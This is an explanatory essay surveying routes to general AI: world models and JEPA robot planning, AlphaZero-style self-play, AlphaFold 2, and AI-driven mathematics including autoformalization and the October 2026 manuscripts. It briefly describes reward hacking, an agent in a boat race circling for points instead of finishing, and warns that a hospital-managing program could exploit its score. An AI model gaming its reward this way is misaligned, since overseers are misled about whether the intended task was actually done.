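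Transformer cites two experiments on this question, and they support different answers. In the first, *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next move in the board game Othello. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C4", from 20 million randomly generated games, without the rules or any picture of the board. After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move about 0.01% of the time.

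To find out how it did this, the researchers trained a second, very small network to predict from the transformer's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. Its error rate was about 1.7%, compared with 26.2% when it was given the activity of an untrained transformer. The researchers then altered the internal activity so that one disc appeared to have the opposite colour, and the transformer's predictions shifted to moves that would be legal on the altered board. This last step is the most convincing because it indicates that the transformer used its internal representation of the board to predict moves.

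In the second experiment, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Justin Chen and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in Manhattan. The models then proposed legal turns almost every time. The researchers also checked whether the models' behaviour was consistent with any real map. If two routes end at the same corner, for example, the same onward journeys should be possible from both, but the models often treated the two cases differently. When the researchers drew the map that the models' answers implied, it contained streets that couldn't exist. Because of this defect, closing just 1% of the streets cut one model's accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%.

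LeCun's claim is too strong if he means that predicting the next token can never produce a world model, but the taxi experiment shows that nearly perfect predictions don't prove that a model has one. Whether a model develops one seems to depend partly on its training data. The Manhattan models trained on random wandering had much better maps than those trained on the shortest routes, and the Othello games were also random. Experts avoid bad positions and wrong turns, so a network that only watches experts learns little about those situations. This supports letting a system explore, as reinforcement learning does. However, both experiments used small models trained on a single kind of data, so they can't show what a frontier model has learned from most of the internet.

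### Predicting codes instead of pixels

If predicting text teaches a language model about text, predicting video might teach a network about the physical world. LeCun worked on this for at least ten years and expected it to succeed before text prediction did. He now concedes that video is much harder. A language model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary because the list is short enough. The number of possible colour pictures of just 256 by 256 pixels is over 470,000 digits long, so no network can list a probability for each. Much of what happens in a video is also unpredictable, such as how each leaf on a tree will move.

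LeCun's solution is to predict less. He compares it with the gas law PV = nRT, which relates pressure, volume and temperature and ignores the position of every molecule. His method, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), trains a network to find a similarly useful summary by itself:

1. An encoder, E, turns the visible part of a scene, x, into a code, which is a long list of numbers.
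2. A second encoder, Ē, turns the continuation, y, into another code.
3. A predictor, P, tries to work out the second code from the first.
4. Training adjusts E and P to reduce the error |P(E(x)) − Ē(y)|, the total difference between the predicted code and the actual one.

Nothing in step 4 compares pixels. If the code leaves out the leaves, the predictor loses nothing by ignoring them.

There is an easy way to cheat. If both encoders give the same constant code for every scene, the prediction is always right and the network has learned nothing. LeCun calls this collapse, and preventing it is the main difficulty. One remedy is never to train Ē on the error at all. After each training step, it moves slightly towards E:

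Ē ← m × Ē + (1 − m) × E, with m just below 1

The predictor then has to match a target that it can't directly move closer to its own prediction. This works in practice, although researchers only partly understand why. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May offered a proof about the JEPA target, but also showed that current models are brittle.

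Video generators partly answer LeCun's objection. They produce one plausible continuation at a time, also without calculating a probability for every possible picture, and the results can look excellent. Researchers at Meta used a robot to test a separate question, whether a machine can use such pictures to decide what to do.

### A robot that plans by search

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a JEPA on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images. They hid parts of each clip and had the network predict the codes of the hidden parts. The largest encoder had about a billion weights. On a test of predicting what a cook will do one second later, its top five guesses included the right action 39.7% of the time, averaged equally across types of action. The previous best system, which had eight times as many weights, scored 27.6%. V-JEPA 2's accuracy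 fell when it had to predict further ahead.

At this stage the network could predict events but not the effects of its own actions. The team froze the encoder and trained a new predictor of about 300 million weights on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The video included both successes and failures, with no labels to tell them apart. For each moment, the predictor received the code of the current picture and the gripper's position and next movement, and learned to predict the code of the next picture.

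A researcher gives the robot a task by supplying a photograph of the desired result, which the system encodes. The system picks 800 possible movements at random, predicts the code that would follow each, and keeps those whose predictions are closest to the goal's code. It picks new candidates close to the best ones and repeats this ten times. The robot makes the best movement, takes a new picture and starts again. Each movement takes about 16 seconds to plan.

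The team tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten attempts at each task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to copy demonstrations. Octo had trained on over a million recorded robot movements before it trained on the same recordings as V-JEPA 2.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
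| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

With 20 attempts per task, a measured success rate of 65% is compatible with a true rate from about 43% to 82%. This uncertainty probably explains why the robot seems better at picking up and placing a cup than at just grasping one. Most of the gaps between the two systems, though, are too large to be due to chance.

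A second comparison tests LeCun's argument about pixels more directly. Assran and colleagues ran the same kind of search with Cosmos, an NVIDIA video generator trained on 20 million hours of video. Cosmos took four minutes to plan each movement, even with a tenth as many candidates, and never succeeded in picking up and placing an object. On the same tasks in the same laboratory, V-JEPA 2 succeeded 80% of the time with the cup and 50% with the box. This result supports planning with codes, although the Meta team adapted Cosmos themselves and believed they were the first to report using it for robot control.

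The robot in this experiment is still far from general. For picking and placing, researchers supplied two photographs of intermediate stages, so people did part of the planning. They also tried several camera positions before finding one that worked. Planning further ahead is hard because prediction errors build up and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. With ten options at each step, there are a hundred two-step plans and ten billion ten-step plans. LeCun hopes to solve this with a hierarchy, which V-JEPA 2 lacks, in which higher levels predict further ahead in less detail, as a traveller plans a flight before deciding which foot to put on the stairs.

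### Space and bodies

Fei-Fei Li, whose collection of photographs made AlexNet possible, also thinks that language alone is not enough. According to *From ImageNet to Spatial AI*, she and her co-founders started World Labs in 2024 because they believed that problems in science, entertainment and robotics require models that can reason about the physical world, an ability Li calls spatial intelligence. A model with this ability should be able to infer that a table has a far side and that the chair behind it still exists when the camera moves away.

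Her technical bet differs from LeCun's in that her company's models generate pictures. The latest, Atlas, predicts new views of a scene much as a language model predicts text. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) claims that the model can reconstruct a place from one image or a few dozen, and does so better than the best specialised systems. Atlas also produces explicit three-dimensional shapes, which addresses a weakness of ordinary video generators. These render "what a viewer would see, not what is", as the company has admitted of one of its own earlier models, so a city may look perfect from above but fall apart when somebody tries to drive through it.

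The company also reports that Atlas improves with more training compute, and expects this to continue. If it does, Li's approach could benefit from scaling as language models did. It's less clear how spatial intelligence would lead to general AI, if general AI is defined by the ability to do cognitive work. A perfect spatial model of an apartment block would not explain why a tenant has stopped paying rent. Supporters of world models hope that the same methods can represent more abstract causes and effects, such as what happens when a firm enters a new market, but they have yet to demonstrate this at any scale.

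The case for robotics is that robots can collect data that is missing from video. A video of a hand closing on an egg doesn't show how hard the fingers press, or what would have happened if the person had gripped it differently. A robot can measure the pressure, try a slightly weaker grip and see what happens. Each attempt produces a record of an action and its result. Training a world model requires such data, and the internet has little of it.

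So far there is very little data for training robots. Start-ups now pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads, Transformer reports. Roboticists can reasonably hope that the shortage will end once robots are useful enough to sell. A company with ten thousand robots working 16 hours a day would record about 58 million hours of video in a year, which no frontier laboratory could download. That is almost a million times as much robot video as V-JEPA 2 learned from.

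V-JEPA 2 supports this argument only in part, because it needed little robot data once its encoder had learned most of what it needed from passive video. If that pattern holds for harder skills, an AI may need a body only for a short final stage of training, and whoever has the most video will have the advantage. But the robot tasks were very simple, and skills that depend on touch may need far more physical experience.

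### Learning without human examples

David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind until 2026, wants to train AI without any human examples. A system that imitates people may have trouble becoming much better than they are, because it also learns their mistakes and blind spots. Silver's best evidence comes from board games.

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which had first learned from human games, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with random moves and only the rules. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports that after three days of playing against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. Self-play may not explain the whole margin, because the new program also had a better network, with residual connections, an idea from computer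 vision. But when the team trained the same network on human games, it played worse than the one that taught itself.

AlphaZero, which followed, applied one method to Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. For each position, its network produces a probability p for every move and a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A search program looks ahead along the moves that p favours and uses v to judge where they lead. The search usually finds better moves than the network would have picked alone, so its own move probabilities, π, can serve as lessons. When the game ends with a result z, training adjusts the network to reduce

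(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small term that discourages large weights. The first part is large when the network misjudged who would win. The second is smallest when the network's preferences match those of the search. A better network then makes the search stronger, which produces better lessons.

Self-play avoids the shortage of rewards that made Karpathy's web agent fail. Two players who move at random still produce plenty of wins and losses, so AlphaZero can learn from its first games. Because it plays against itself, its opponent is always at about the right level.

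AlphaZero played 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, then the leading chess program, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. DeepMind used the same learning method for each kind of game but trained a separate network, so skill at one did not carry over to another. Silver hopes to extend that method from games to the rest of the world.

The games had two features that most work lacks. Their rules are fixed and known, so a computer can simulate them perfectly and very fast. AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess against itself, while a person who played ten games a day for 30 years would finish about 110,000. The games also have a clear reward. When OpenAI researchers rewarded a program for points in a boat race, it drove in circles to collect more points instead of finishing. Training a program to manage a hospital this way would require a score for good management, and the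 program could learn to exploit any flaw in that score.

MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learned its own model of each game instead of being given one, and searched within that model. The model's internal codes did not have to reproduce the board or the screen. This is close to what LeCun proposes, and it suggests that his research programme and Silver's could eventually merge. MuZero still needed a game it could play millions of times and a score to aim for.

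Sutton doubts that simulation can replace the world. He taught Silver and helped to invent temporal-difference learning, an early method for learning from reward. According to Sequoia Capital, he and Khurram Javed, his co-founder at Oak Lab, hold a "big world hypothesis". They think the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's knowledge is always approximate and needs constant updating. If they're right, AlphaZero's success is a poor guide to the real world, because a game is one of the few things a computer can simulate exactly. Their view also favours robots and other systems that learn while they work, even if they learn slowly.

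### The bets in late 2026

Investors have put more than $3.3 billion into four companies pursuing these approaches, most of it into companies with little or nothing to sell. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Ineffable Intelligence, which Silver founded, raised over $1 billion in April, and World Labs had raised $1 billion earlier in the year. Odyssey, Oliver Cameron's world-model company, raised $310 million.

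LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* noted that AMI Labs had no product or research result in its own name when it raised the money. Its founders could point to earlier work, including VL-JEPA, a model that connects vision with language. It reportedly matched slightly larger models on visual tasks with 2.85 times fewer decoding operations, a useful gain in efficiency but not a large advance in ability. In September Michael Rabbat, an AMI vice-president who had worked on V-JEPA 2, said the company was still in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

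CNA's *AMD to buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs* reported that the chipmaker AMD agreed on 28 September to buy World Labs for about $8.2 billion in shares, and that Fei-Fei Li would become AMD's chief scientist. AMD expects the research to guide the design of its future chips and software, which is a sensible reason to buy the company even if spatial intelligence doesn't lead to general AI. World Labs announced Atlas in September and released it on 12 November. Earlier in November it released Frameboy, a demonstration that lets people walk around generated worlds in a web browser. IT之家's *李飞飞 World Labs 团队发布“游戏掌机”Frameboy*, a Chinese report, found the controls slightly jerky at no more than 15 frames a second, even with the demonstration running on powerful data-centre processors.

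Silver's company is harder to judge. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reported that in June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reported that by September investors valued it at $5 billion and it had named six new recruits co-founders, some of them from Google DeepMind. Neither the recruits nor the computers are evidence that the method works outside games. Better evidence would be a system that learned something like bookkeeping from practice, without first training on human text.

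Cameron's comparison of today's world models to GPT-2 is still the most useful yardstick. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights, its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion, and V-JEPA 2 has about a billion. If world models respond to scale as language models did, they may have a lot of easy improvement ahead of them, but the early signs are mixed. In the V-JEPA 2 experiments, using eleven times as many videos raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by only one point, and tripling the size of the encoder added another 1.5, though accuracy was already above 84% and had limited room to rise.

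GPT-6 Astra came seven years after GPT-2. If world models take as long, they will reach a comparable stage in about 2033. They could get there sooner, because their developers already have large data centres and experience with scaling. But most of GPT-3's training text was available on the internet, and nobody has yet recorded an equivalent supply of actions and their consequences.

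## The case for protein structure prediction and mathematics

Roboticists still have to record most of the data they need, but some sciences have been collecting theirs for decades. Biologists keep a public archive of protein shapes measured in the laboratory, and mathematicians have centuries of published proofs. Both fields also have very hard problems whose answers can be checked objectively, by comparing a predicted shape with the measured one or by checking a proof for errors.

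A field like this could find a general method more or less by accident. Its researchers would try many ideas and use an objective test to reject those that sound good but don't work. A method that passed might be useful far beyond the original problem, and its discovery would surprise people who follow only AI research. AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is the obvious example, though it shows how such a surprise can happen more than it gives a reason to expect general AI from biology. For mathematics, Szegedy (2020) made an explicit forecast in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that an AI could learn general-purpose reasoning by translating ordinary mathematics into a form that a computer can check.

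### Predicting the shape of a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and that shape largely determines what the protein can do, such as carry oxygen or cut up other molecules. According to Nielsen's *How is AI impacting science?* (2023), reading a protein's sequence costs no more than cents, but measuring its shape routinely takes months.

For decades researchers tried to calculate a protein's shape from physics, but the simulations were too slow and the energy formulas too crude. Evolution provided a better clue. Suppose two amino acids are far apart in the chain but touch in the folded protein. If a mutation makes one of them bigger, the protein may fall apart unless the other becomes smaller. The two positions therefore tend to change together across thousands of related proteins from different species, so a correlation between two positions suggests that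 they are close in space. *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, a 2026 essay by couteiral, a reviewer of the AlphaFold 2 paper, dates this idea to 1994. It didn't work reasonably well until the 2010s, partly because two positions can also change together when both touch a third but not each other.

The field also got a good test in 1994. CASP is a contest that takes place every two years, in which entrants predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have measured, or soon will, but have not published. The usual score is the global distance test, or GDT:

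GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1 ångström of their measured positions after a program has laid the predicted structure over the measured one. P₂, P₄ and P₈ use limits of 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. A prediction that put every amino acid exactly 3 ångströms from its measured position would score 50.

*AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (AlQuraishi, 2020) gives a rough guide to the scores. Random predictions score about 20, predictions with the right overall layout about 50, and those with an accurate layout about 70. Above 90, the small details are right too. Through most of the 2010s, CASP winners scored between 30 and 50 on the hardest proteins.

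DeepMind first entered CASP, the protein structure prediction contest, in 2018, and its original AlphaFold made the best prediction for about a third of the targets. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets, with a median score of 92.4 out of 100. Its typical error in backbone positions was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next-best method.

When AlQuraishi heard that DeepMind was going to call protein structure prediction solved, he assumed it had reached a median score of about 80. He had not expected most predictions to pass 90 until the late 2020s. People compared the result to AlexNet's victory in the ImageNet contest, but AlQuraishi thought that comparison far too modest and said it was more like getting the image-recognition accuracy of 2020 in 2012. He was surprised even though he had built a neural network for the same problem, so reading the biology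 journals would not have been enough to predict the result.

He used "solved" to mean that AlphaFold 2 predicts the approximate shape of an ordinary single-chain protein correctly more than 90% of the time, if it has related sequences to work from. How the chain folds into that shape is a separate problem that remains unsolved.

### Inside AlphaFold 2

The program is worth following step by step, because the strong form of the argument depends on whether anything in it is a general method. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe roughly this procedure:

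1. **Find relatives.** A search program looks through databases of genetic sequences for proteins related to the target and lines them up in a table, with a row for each protein and a column for each position in the chain. It also looks for measured shapes of similar proteins.
2. **Set up a table of pairs.** A second table has an entry for every pair of positions, or about 45,000 pairs for a chain of 300. Each entry is a list of numbers that will come to describe how the two amino acids sit relative to each other.
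3. **Exchange information.** For each pair of positions, the network multiplies features from the two columns of the first table and adds up the results over all the relatives, so correlated mutations leave a trace in the pair table. The pair table in turn influences which positions the network compares when it next reads the sequences.
4. **Check the triangles.** If A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 5 from C, then A and C can't be 30 apart. The network therefore updates each pair using the other two sides of every triangle that contains it.
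5. **Repeat.** Steps 3 and 4 happen in 48 successive blocks of layers.
6. **Build the shape.** The structure module treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece. All the pieces start at the same point, and the module moves and turns them into place. They don't have to stay connected while they move, which avoids the puzzle of threading a chain through itself.
7. **Recycle.** The result goes back into the network as an input, and the whole process runs again, for four passes in all.

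In simplified form, one of the triangle updates in step 4 adds to the entry for positions i and j the sum

Σₖ a(i,k) × b(j,k)

where k runs over all the other positions, and a and b are features that the network computes from the pair table. Nothing in the sum mentions a law of physics. It just gives the network a convenient way to learn that distances have to be consistent.

Jumper and colleagues looked at how the predicted shape develops by training an extra structure module for each of the network's 48 blocks, which gave them 192 intermediate shapes over the four passes. The network found the right shape for some proteins within a few layers, but it kept rearranging the pieces of one protein from the virus that causes COVID-19 almost to the end.

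AlphaFold 2 was tiny by the standards of frontier laboratories. It has 93 million weights, and couteiral estimates that training it would cost about $80,000 at 2026 prices. The estimate leaves out salaries and failed experiments, but it supports one part of the general argument, that a breakthrough need not require billions of dollars.

AlphaFold 2 also needed little data. Nielsen describes an experiment in which researchers retrained OpenFold, a near-copy of AlphaFold 2, on only 10,000 of the roughly 170,000 measured structures. It performed about as well as the full version, and with 1,000 structures it matched the 2018 AlphaFold. Language models are often criticised for poor sample efficiency, so a general system that learned from this little data would be very valuable. But much of the efficiency seems to come from geometry that the designers built in, such as the triangle rule, and fields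 like contract law have no obvious equivalent.

### Where the parts came from

Many of AlphaFold 2's parts came from mainstream AI research:

| Part | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Attention, which weighs how relevant positions are to one another | Language models, then computer vision |
| Hiding some amino acids and training the network to fill them in | BERT, a Google language model |
| Training on the network's own confident predictions | Image recognition |
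| Recycling | Related to methods in computer vision |
| Tables of related sequences | Protein research |
| Triangle updates | New, designed for points in space |
| Structure module | New, designed for molecules |

It is much harder to name a part that was developed for protein structure prediction and then became standard in general systems. The new parts assume that the data describes objects in three-dimensional space, which text doesn't. They may not be essential for proteins either. couteiral reports that researchers at Apple have since shown that a small variation on an ordinary transformer can predict protein structures. AlphaFold 3 replaced the structure module with a diffusion model, a method best known from image generators.

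AlphaFold 2's builders also came from AI. David Silver, who led the work on Go, and Demis Hassabis both co-wrote the AlphaFold 2 paper. Someone watching DeepMind closely would have been watching the right lab, but might not have learned much. When John Jumper interviewed for the team that he later led, nobody would admit that it worked on protein structure. He guessed because the interviewer knew the word "coevolution".

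AlphaFold 2 is weak evidence that biology will discover a general method on its own, because an AI laboratory developed it by adding some geometry to methods from language and vision. Biologists had supplied the data and the test for the problem it solved.

### Proteins and genomes as languages

A purer test of the idea is to train a language model on biological sequences and see how far its abilities generalize. Meta's ESM-2 learned to fill in hidden amino acids in tens of millions of protein sequences. To do this well, it had to learn the same correlations that biologists had looked for in tables of related proteins. A companion program, ESMFold, uses ESM-2's internal activity to predict protein shapes without searching for related proteins. It is much faster than AlphaFold 2 but less accurate on average.

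Its successor, ESM3, has 98 billion weights. Its developers used it to design a fluorescent protein whose sequence is only 58% identical to that of the closest known fluorescent protein, and the new protein glowed when they made it in the lab. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, was trained to predict the next letter of DNA using 9.3 trillion letters from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms. Evolution tends to remove harmful mutations, so such a model assigns them low probabilities, which can help researchers identify them.

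These are large models, and ESM3's training took about a sixth as much compute as Llama 3's. But a model trained only on amino acid or DNA sequences can't read an invoice, however large it is, and being good at predicting mutations doesn't obviously help it with other tasks. Language models became broad because people write about almost everything. Nielsen mentions a common guess among informed people in 2023 that ChatGPT wrote better code than a specialised coding tool because it had also been trained on so much ordinary text. If breadth of data makes a system general, then training on data from a single science is a handicap, even when that data is objective and plentiful.

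Biologists working on protein structure prediction might still find a learning method that others could apply to broader data. For now, they mostly borrow methods from other fields, since ESM-2 and similar models are adapted from language models.

### Why progress slowed

DeepMind has published nearly 215 million predicted structures, and AlphaFold 2 has changed how biologists design new proteins. They can now reject many bad designs on a computer before making any, and the success rate of designs rose about tenfold within months. But progress on prediction itself has been disappointing given that Isomorphic Labs, the DeepMind sister company behind the later models, has raised more than $2.5 billion. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, extended the method to drugs, DNA and other molecules, but couteiral considers its predictions much less trustworthy.

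The protein CDK2 has a pocket that holds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. In one experiment, researchers replaced every amino acid in the pocket with glycine, the smallest one, which removed the parts that hold the ATP in place. AlphaFold 3 and three similar models still put the ATP exactly where it was before. The models also put it there when the researchers filled the pocket with bulky amino acids that left no room for it.

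In couteiral's view, the models have mostly learned the evolutionary relationships among proteins rather than their physics. Drugs have no evolutionary relatives, so the method has little information to use for them. A newer system, IsoDDE, reportedly about doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest cases, but Isomorphic has disclosed too little for outsiders to tell whether the improvement comes from a better method or private data.

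This is a serious objection to the general argument. Any method that passes the test can solve a hard problem with an objective test, however narrow the method is. For single proteins, the statistical patterns left by evolution were enough, so researchers didn't have to find a more general method.

The diagnosis may be slightly too harsh. Newly designed proteins have no evolutionary relatives, yet AlphaFold 2 is good at judging whether they will fold as planned. It must have learned something about which shapes are stable, though couteiral points out that designers choose simple, regular shapes, which makes the task easier. CASP could help settle the matter if future rounds include more targets without useful evolutionary data.

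### Szegedy's route through mathematics

Mathematics is a better candidate than biology because proofs exercise reasoning directly, and a system cannot rely on anything equivalent to biology's evolutionary record. Proofs can also be tested more strictly than any laboratory measurement allows. In a proof assistant such as Lean or HOL Light, a mathematician writes a proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel accepts only steps that follow from the rules of logic. However, formal proofs are laborious to write, and the one for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took more than 20 person-years.

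Szegedy wanted AI to do this translation, which he called autoformalization. In a 2019 draft of his paper, he predicted that machines would surpass people in general reasoning within a decade, and said the best chance of getting there was to build a superhuman mathematician first. He argued that we can reason mathematically about anything we can specify precisely, such as a computer chip or a physical theory, so a system that could learn to reason in virtually any area of mathematics should be able to learn any science once somebody has formalised it.

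Szegedy argues that a program that skipped the translation and explored formal mathematics alone, as AlphaZero explored chess, would probably fail. Mathematics has no opponent whose strength rises with the player's own, the number of possible moves is practically unlimited, and a failed proof attempt gives little indication of how close it came. Nobody knows how to specify which theorems are interesting, either, so the program might develop what he calls "alien mathematics" that people couldn't decipher. Learning from human textbooks would solve this problem, but only a tiny part of them exists in formal language.

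His proposed system would work in a loop:

1. **Translation.** One network looks at a picture of a page, p, and predicts a code, a(p), for the formal version of the statement on it. Like LeCun's JEPA, it predicts a list of numbers instead of the thing itself.
2. **Proof search.** A second network starts from theorems that the system has already proved and applies valid steps of reasoning, aiming for a theorem, s, whose own code, e(s), is close to the predicted one.
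3. **Verification.** The kernel allows only valid steps, so every theorem the search reaches is true. If the distance |e(s) − a(p)| is small and the theorem isn't trivial, the system accepts it as a translation of the page.
4. **Retraining.** The accepted pairs of pages and theorems become training data for the networks, and the loop starts again.

Better translation gives the search more targets, and better reasoning fills larger gaps in the informal proofs. Even failed searches are useful, because the program can treat whatever theorem it reached as the target and learn how to reach it. This is one way to address the shortage of rewards that made Karpathy's web agent fail.

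A kernel is also an unusually reliable source of rewards. A program can't get a sound kernel to accept a false step, whereas OpenAI's boat-racing program could collect points without finishing the race. The weak point is the translation. Suppose a page states that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and the system translates this as "there are infinitely many whole numbers". It will easily find a proof, the kernel will accept it, and the network will learn from a mistranslation. Szegedy lists this as one of four ways the loop could fail. The system might also start out too weak to improve, get stuck on statements it can never prove, or master one area of mathematics and fail to reach the next.

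### What happened instead

Szegedy expected the loop to produce strong language understanding, but ordinary pre-training produced it first. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), which he co-wrote, found that existing language models could translate 25.3% of a set of competition problems perfectly into formal statements, without the kind of bootstrapping he had proposed.

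DeepMind's AlphaProof of 2024 is probably the closest anyone has come to his plan. A language model translated a large collection of problems into Lean, and a version of AlphaZero's method searched for proofs and learned from the ones it found. Together with a separate geometry program, AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

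A year later, an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 points on the 2025 Olympiad problems, enough for gold. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that the model wrote its proofs in plain English, without Lean or any other tools. OpenAI described it as a general-purpose reasoning model. Three former medallists marked the proofs. Prediction markets had given AI a less than 20% chance of winning gold that year under slightly stricter rules.

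Research results followed in July 2026, when Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who later announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture says that a map made of polynomials can be reversed if its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. In Alpöge's example, the determinant is −2 everywhere, yet three different points land in the same place, so the map can't be reversed (Fortune, 2026). Anyone with a computer algebra program can check this, which makes it one of the least disputable AI results. But such results can come without an explanation of why they work, as this one did for Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem.

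In August OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten problems that had been open for at least a decade, and in September, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), Anthropic and Google reported results of their own. All three are frontier laboratories. This is nearly the opposite of the forecast that a mathematical AI would develop outside the mainstream and then become general.

### The October manuscripts

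In its largest release, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model it has not named or released. They fall into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so if each family answers roughly one problem, the model produced something worth publishing for about one in eleven. An average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

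International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists extraordinary claims, including proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture (a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately) and of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Most results came from one fixed procedure, but Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes exceptions, including the work on the Riemann zeta function.

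Nobody yet knows how much of it is right. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. That is a low rate of known errors, but experts had had only a day to find them. OpenAI had consulted an advisory group of mathematicians about the release, but the group has not endorsed the results. The group had urged companies to disclose their models, prompts and computing costs, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI published computing estimates but not the prompts.

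Some mathematicians objected to the release itself. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, shared a statement from a group that called it a show of power and asked researchers to stop working with OpenAI. Timothy Gowers, another leading mathematician, had already said that within the year AI had gone from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to roughly that of a top researcher.

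### What a proof checker misses

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, which rules out sign errors in the proof, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. One wrong definition can make the formal version of a famous conjecture easy to prove. Slides from the Topos Institute (2026) list such mismatches among the main challenges for large-scale autoformalization.

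Lean doesn't check for originality either. The ten August results came with complete formal proofs. Quartz (2026) reports that they contained no instance of "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step in Lean. But experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. People also helped write the manuscripts and the Lean code, although OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* attributes the mathematical arguments to the model.

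Szegedy's forecast about translation has been much more accurate than his account of how it would happen. The start-up Math, Inc. gave its system, Gauss, only a research paper on the best way to pack spheres in 24 dimensions. Gauss translated it into about 120,000 lines of Lean, which have since passed verification, according to Scientific American. This would still fail in many areas of mathematics because Lean lacks their basic definitions.

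### From proofs to other work

If general models already do research mathematics, Szegedy's last step, that their reasoning should carry over to everything else, should be easy to test. So far it has carried over only partly, since Astra still does far better at hard mathematics than at professional work. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, an online essay, describes a possible future in which an AI can settle in a few hours any question that a human mathematician could have settled in ten years, while AI has automated relatively little other work.

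The weakest part of Szegedy's argument is probably the condition that somebody has formalised the subject first. A chip design can be written down exactly, but a manager deciding which of two suppliers is more likely to go bankrupt has no axioms to start from, and much of the work is deciding which facts matter. In *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?*, a sceptical essay about Szegedy's forecast, siliconreckoner asks whether there is a single "human level" even within mathematics.

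Some evidence supports Szegedy's view. The OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek said that the reinforcement learning system behind the 2025 Olympiad result also helped to train ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer, and a model that came second in a programming contest after writing code for nearly ten hours. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) quotes Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University. He says companies are so interested in the field because they are coming to believe that the key to general intelligence is to combine the insights of machine learning with the precision of mathematics.

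However, a training method can work on several kinds of task without the skills it teaches transferring between them. To test whether skill at proofs transfers, a laboratory could train two otherwise identical models, one with a lot of practice at proofs and one without, and compare them on work that no program can mark. Only the frontier laboratories could run this experiment at full scale.

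## The case for neuroscience and cognitive science

The human brain already has the abilities that people want from general AI. A mathematician can learn to run a business, while nobody yet knows how far a model's skill at proofs carries over to other work. The brain also runs on about 20 watts and learns from far less text than a large language model. Someone who read for eight hours a day from birth to age 80 would read about 3.5 billion words, less than a thousandth of Llama 3's training text. If researchers found out how the brain learns, they could try to build a machine that learns the same way.

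### Two precedents

Psychology gave AI one of its basic ideas in the late 1950s, when the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks. In its simplest form, a perceptron is a single unit that answers 1 if the weighted total of its inputs is above a threshold and 0 if it isn't. After each answer, y, it adjusts the weight, w, on every input, x, by the rule

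w ← w + α(t − y)x

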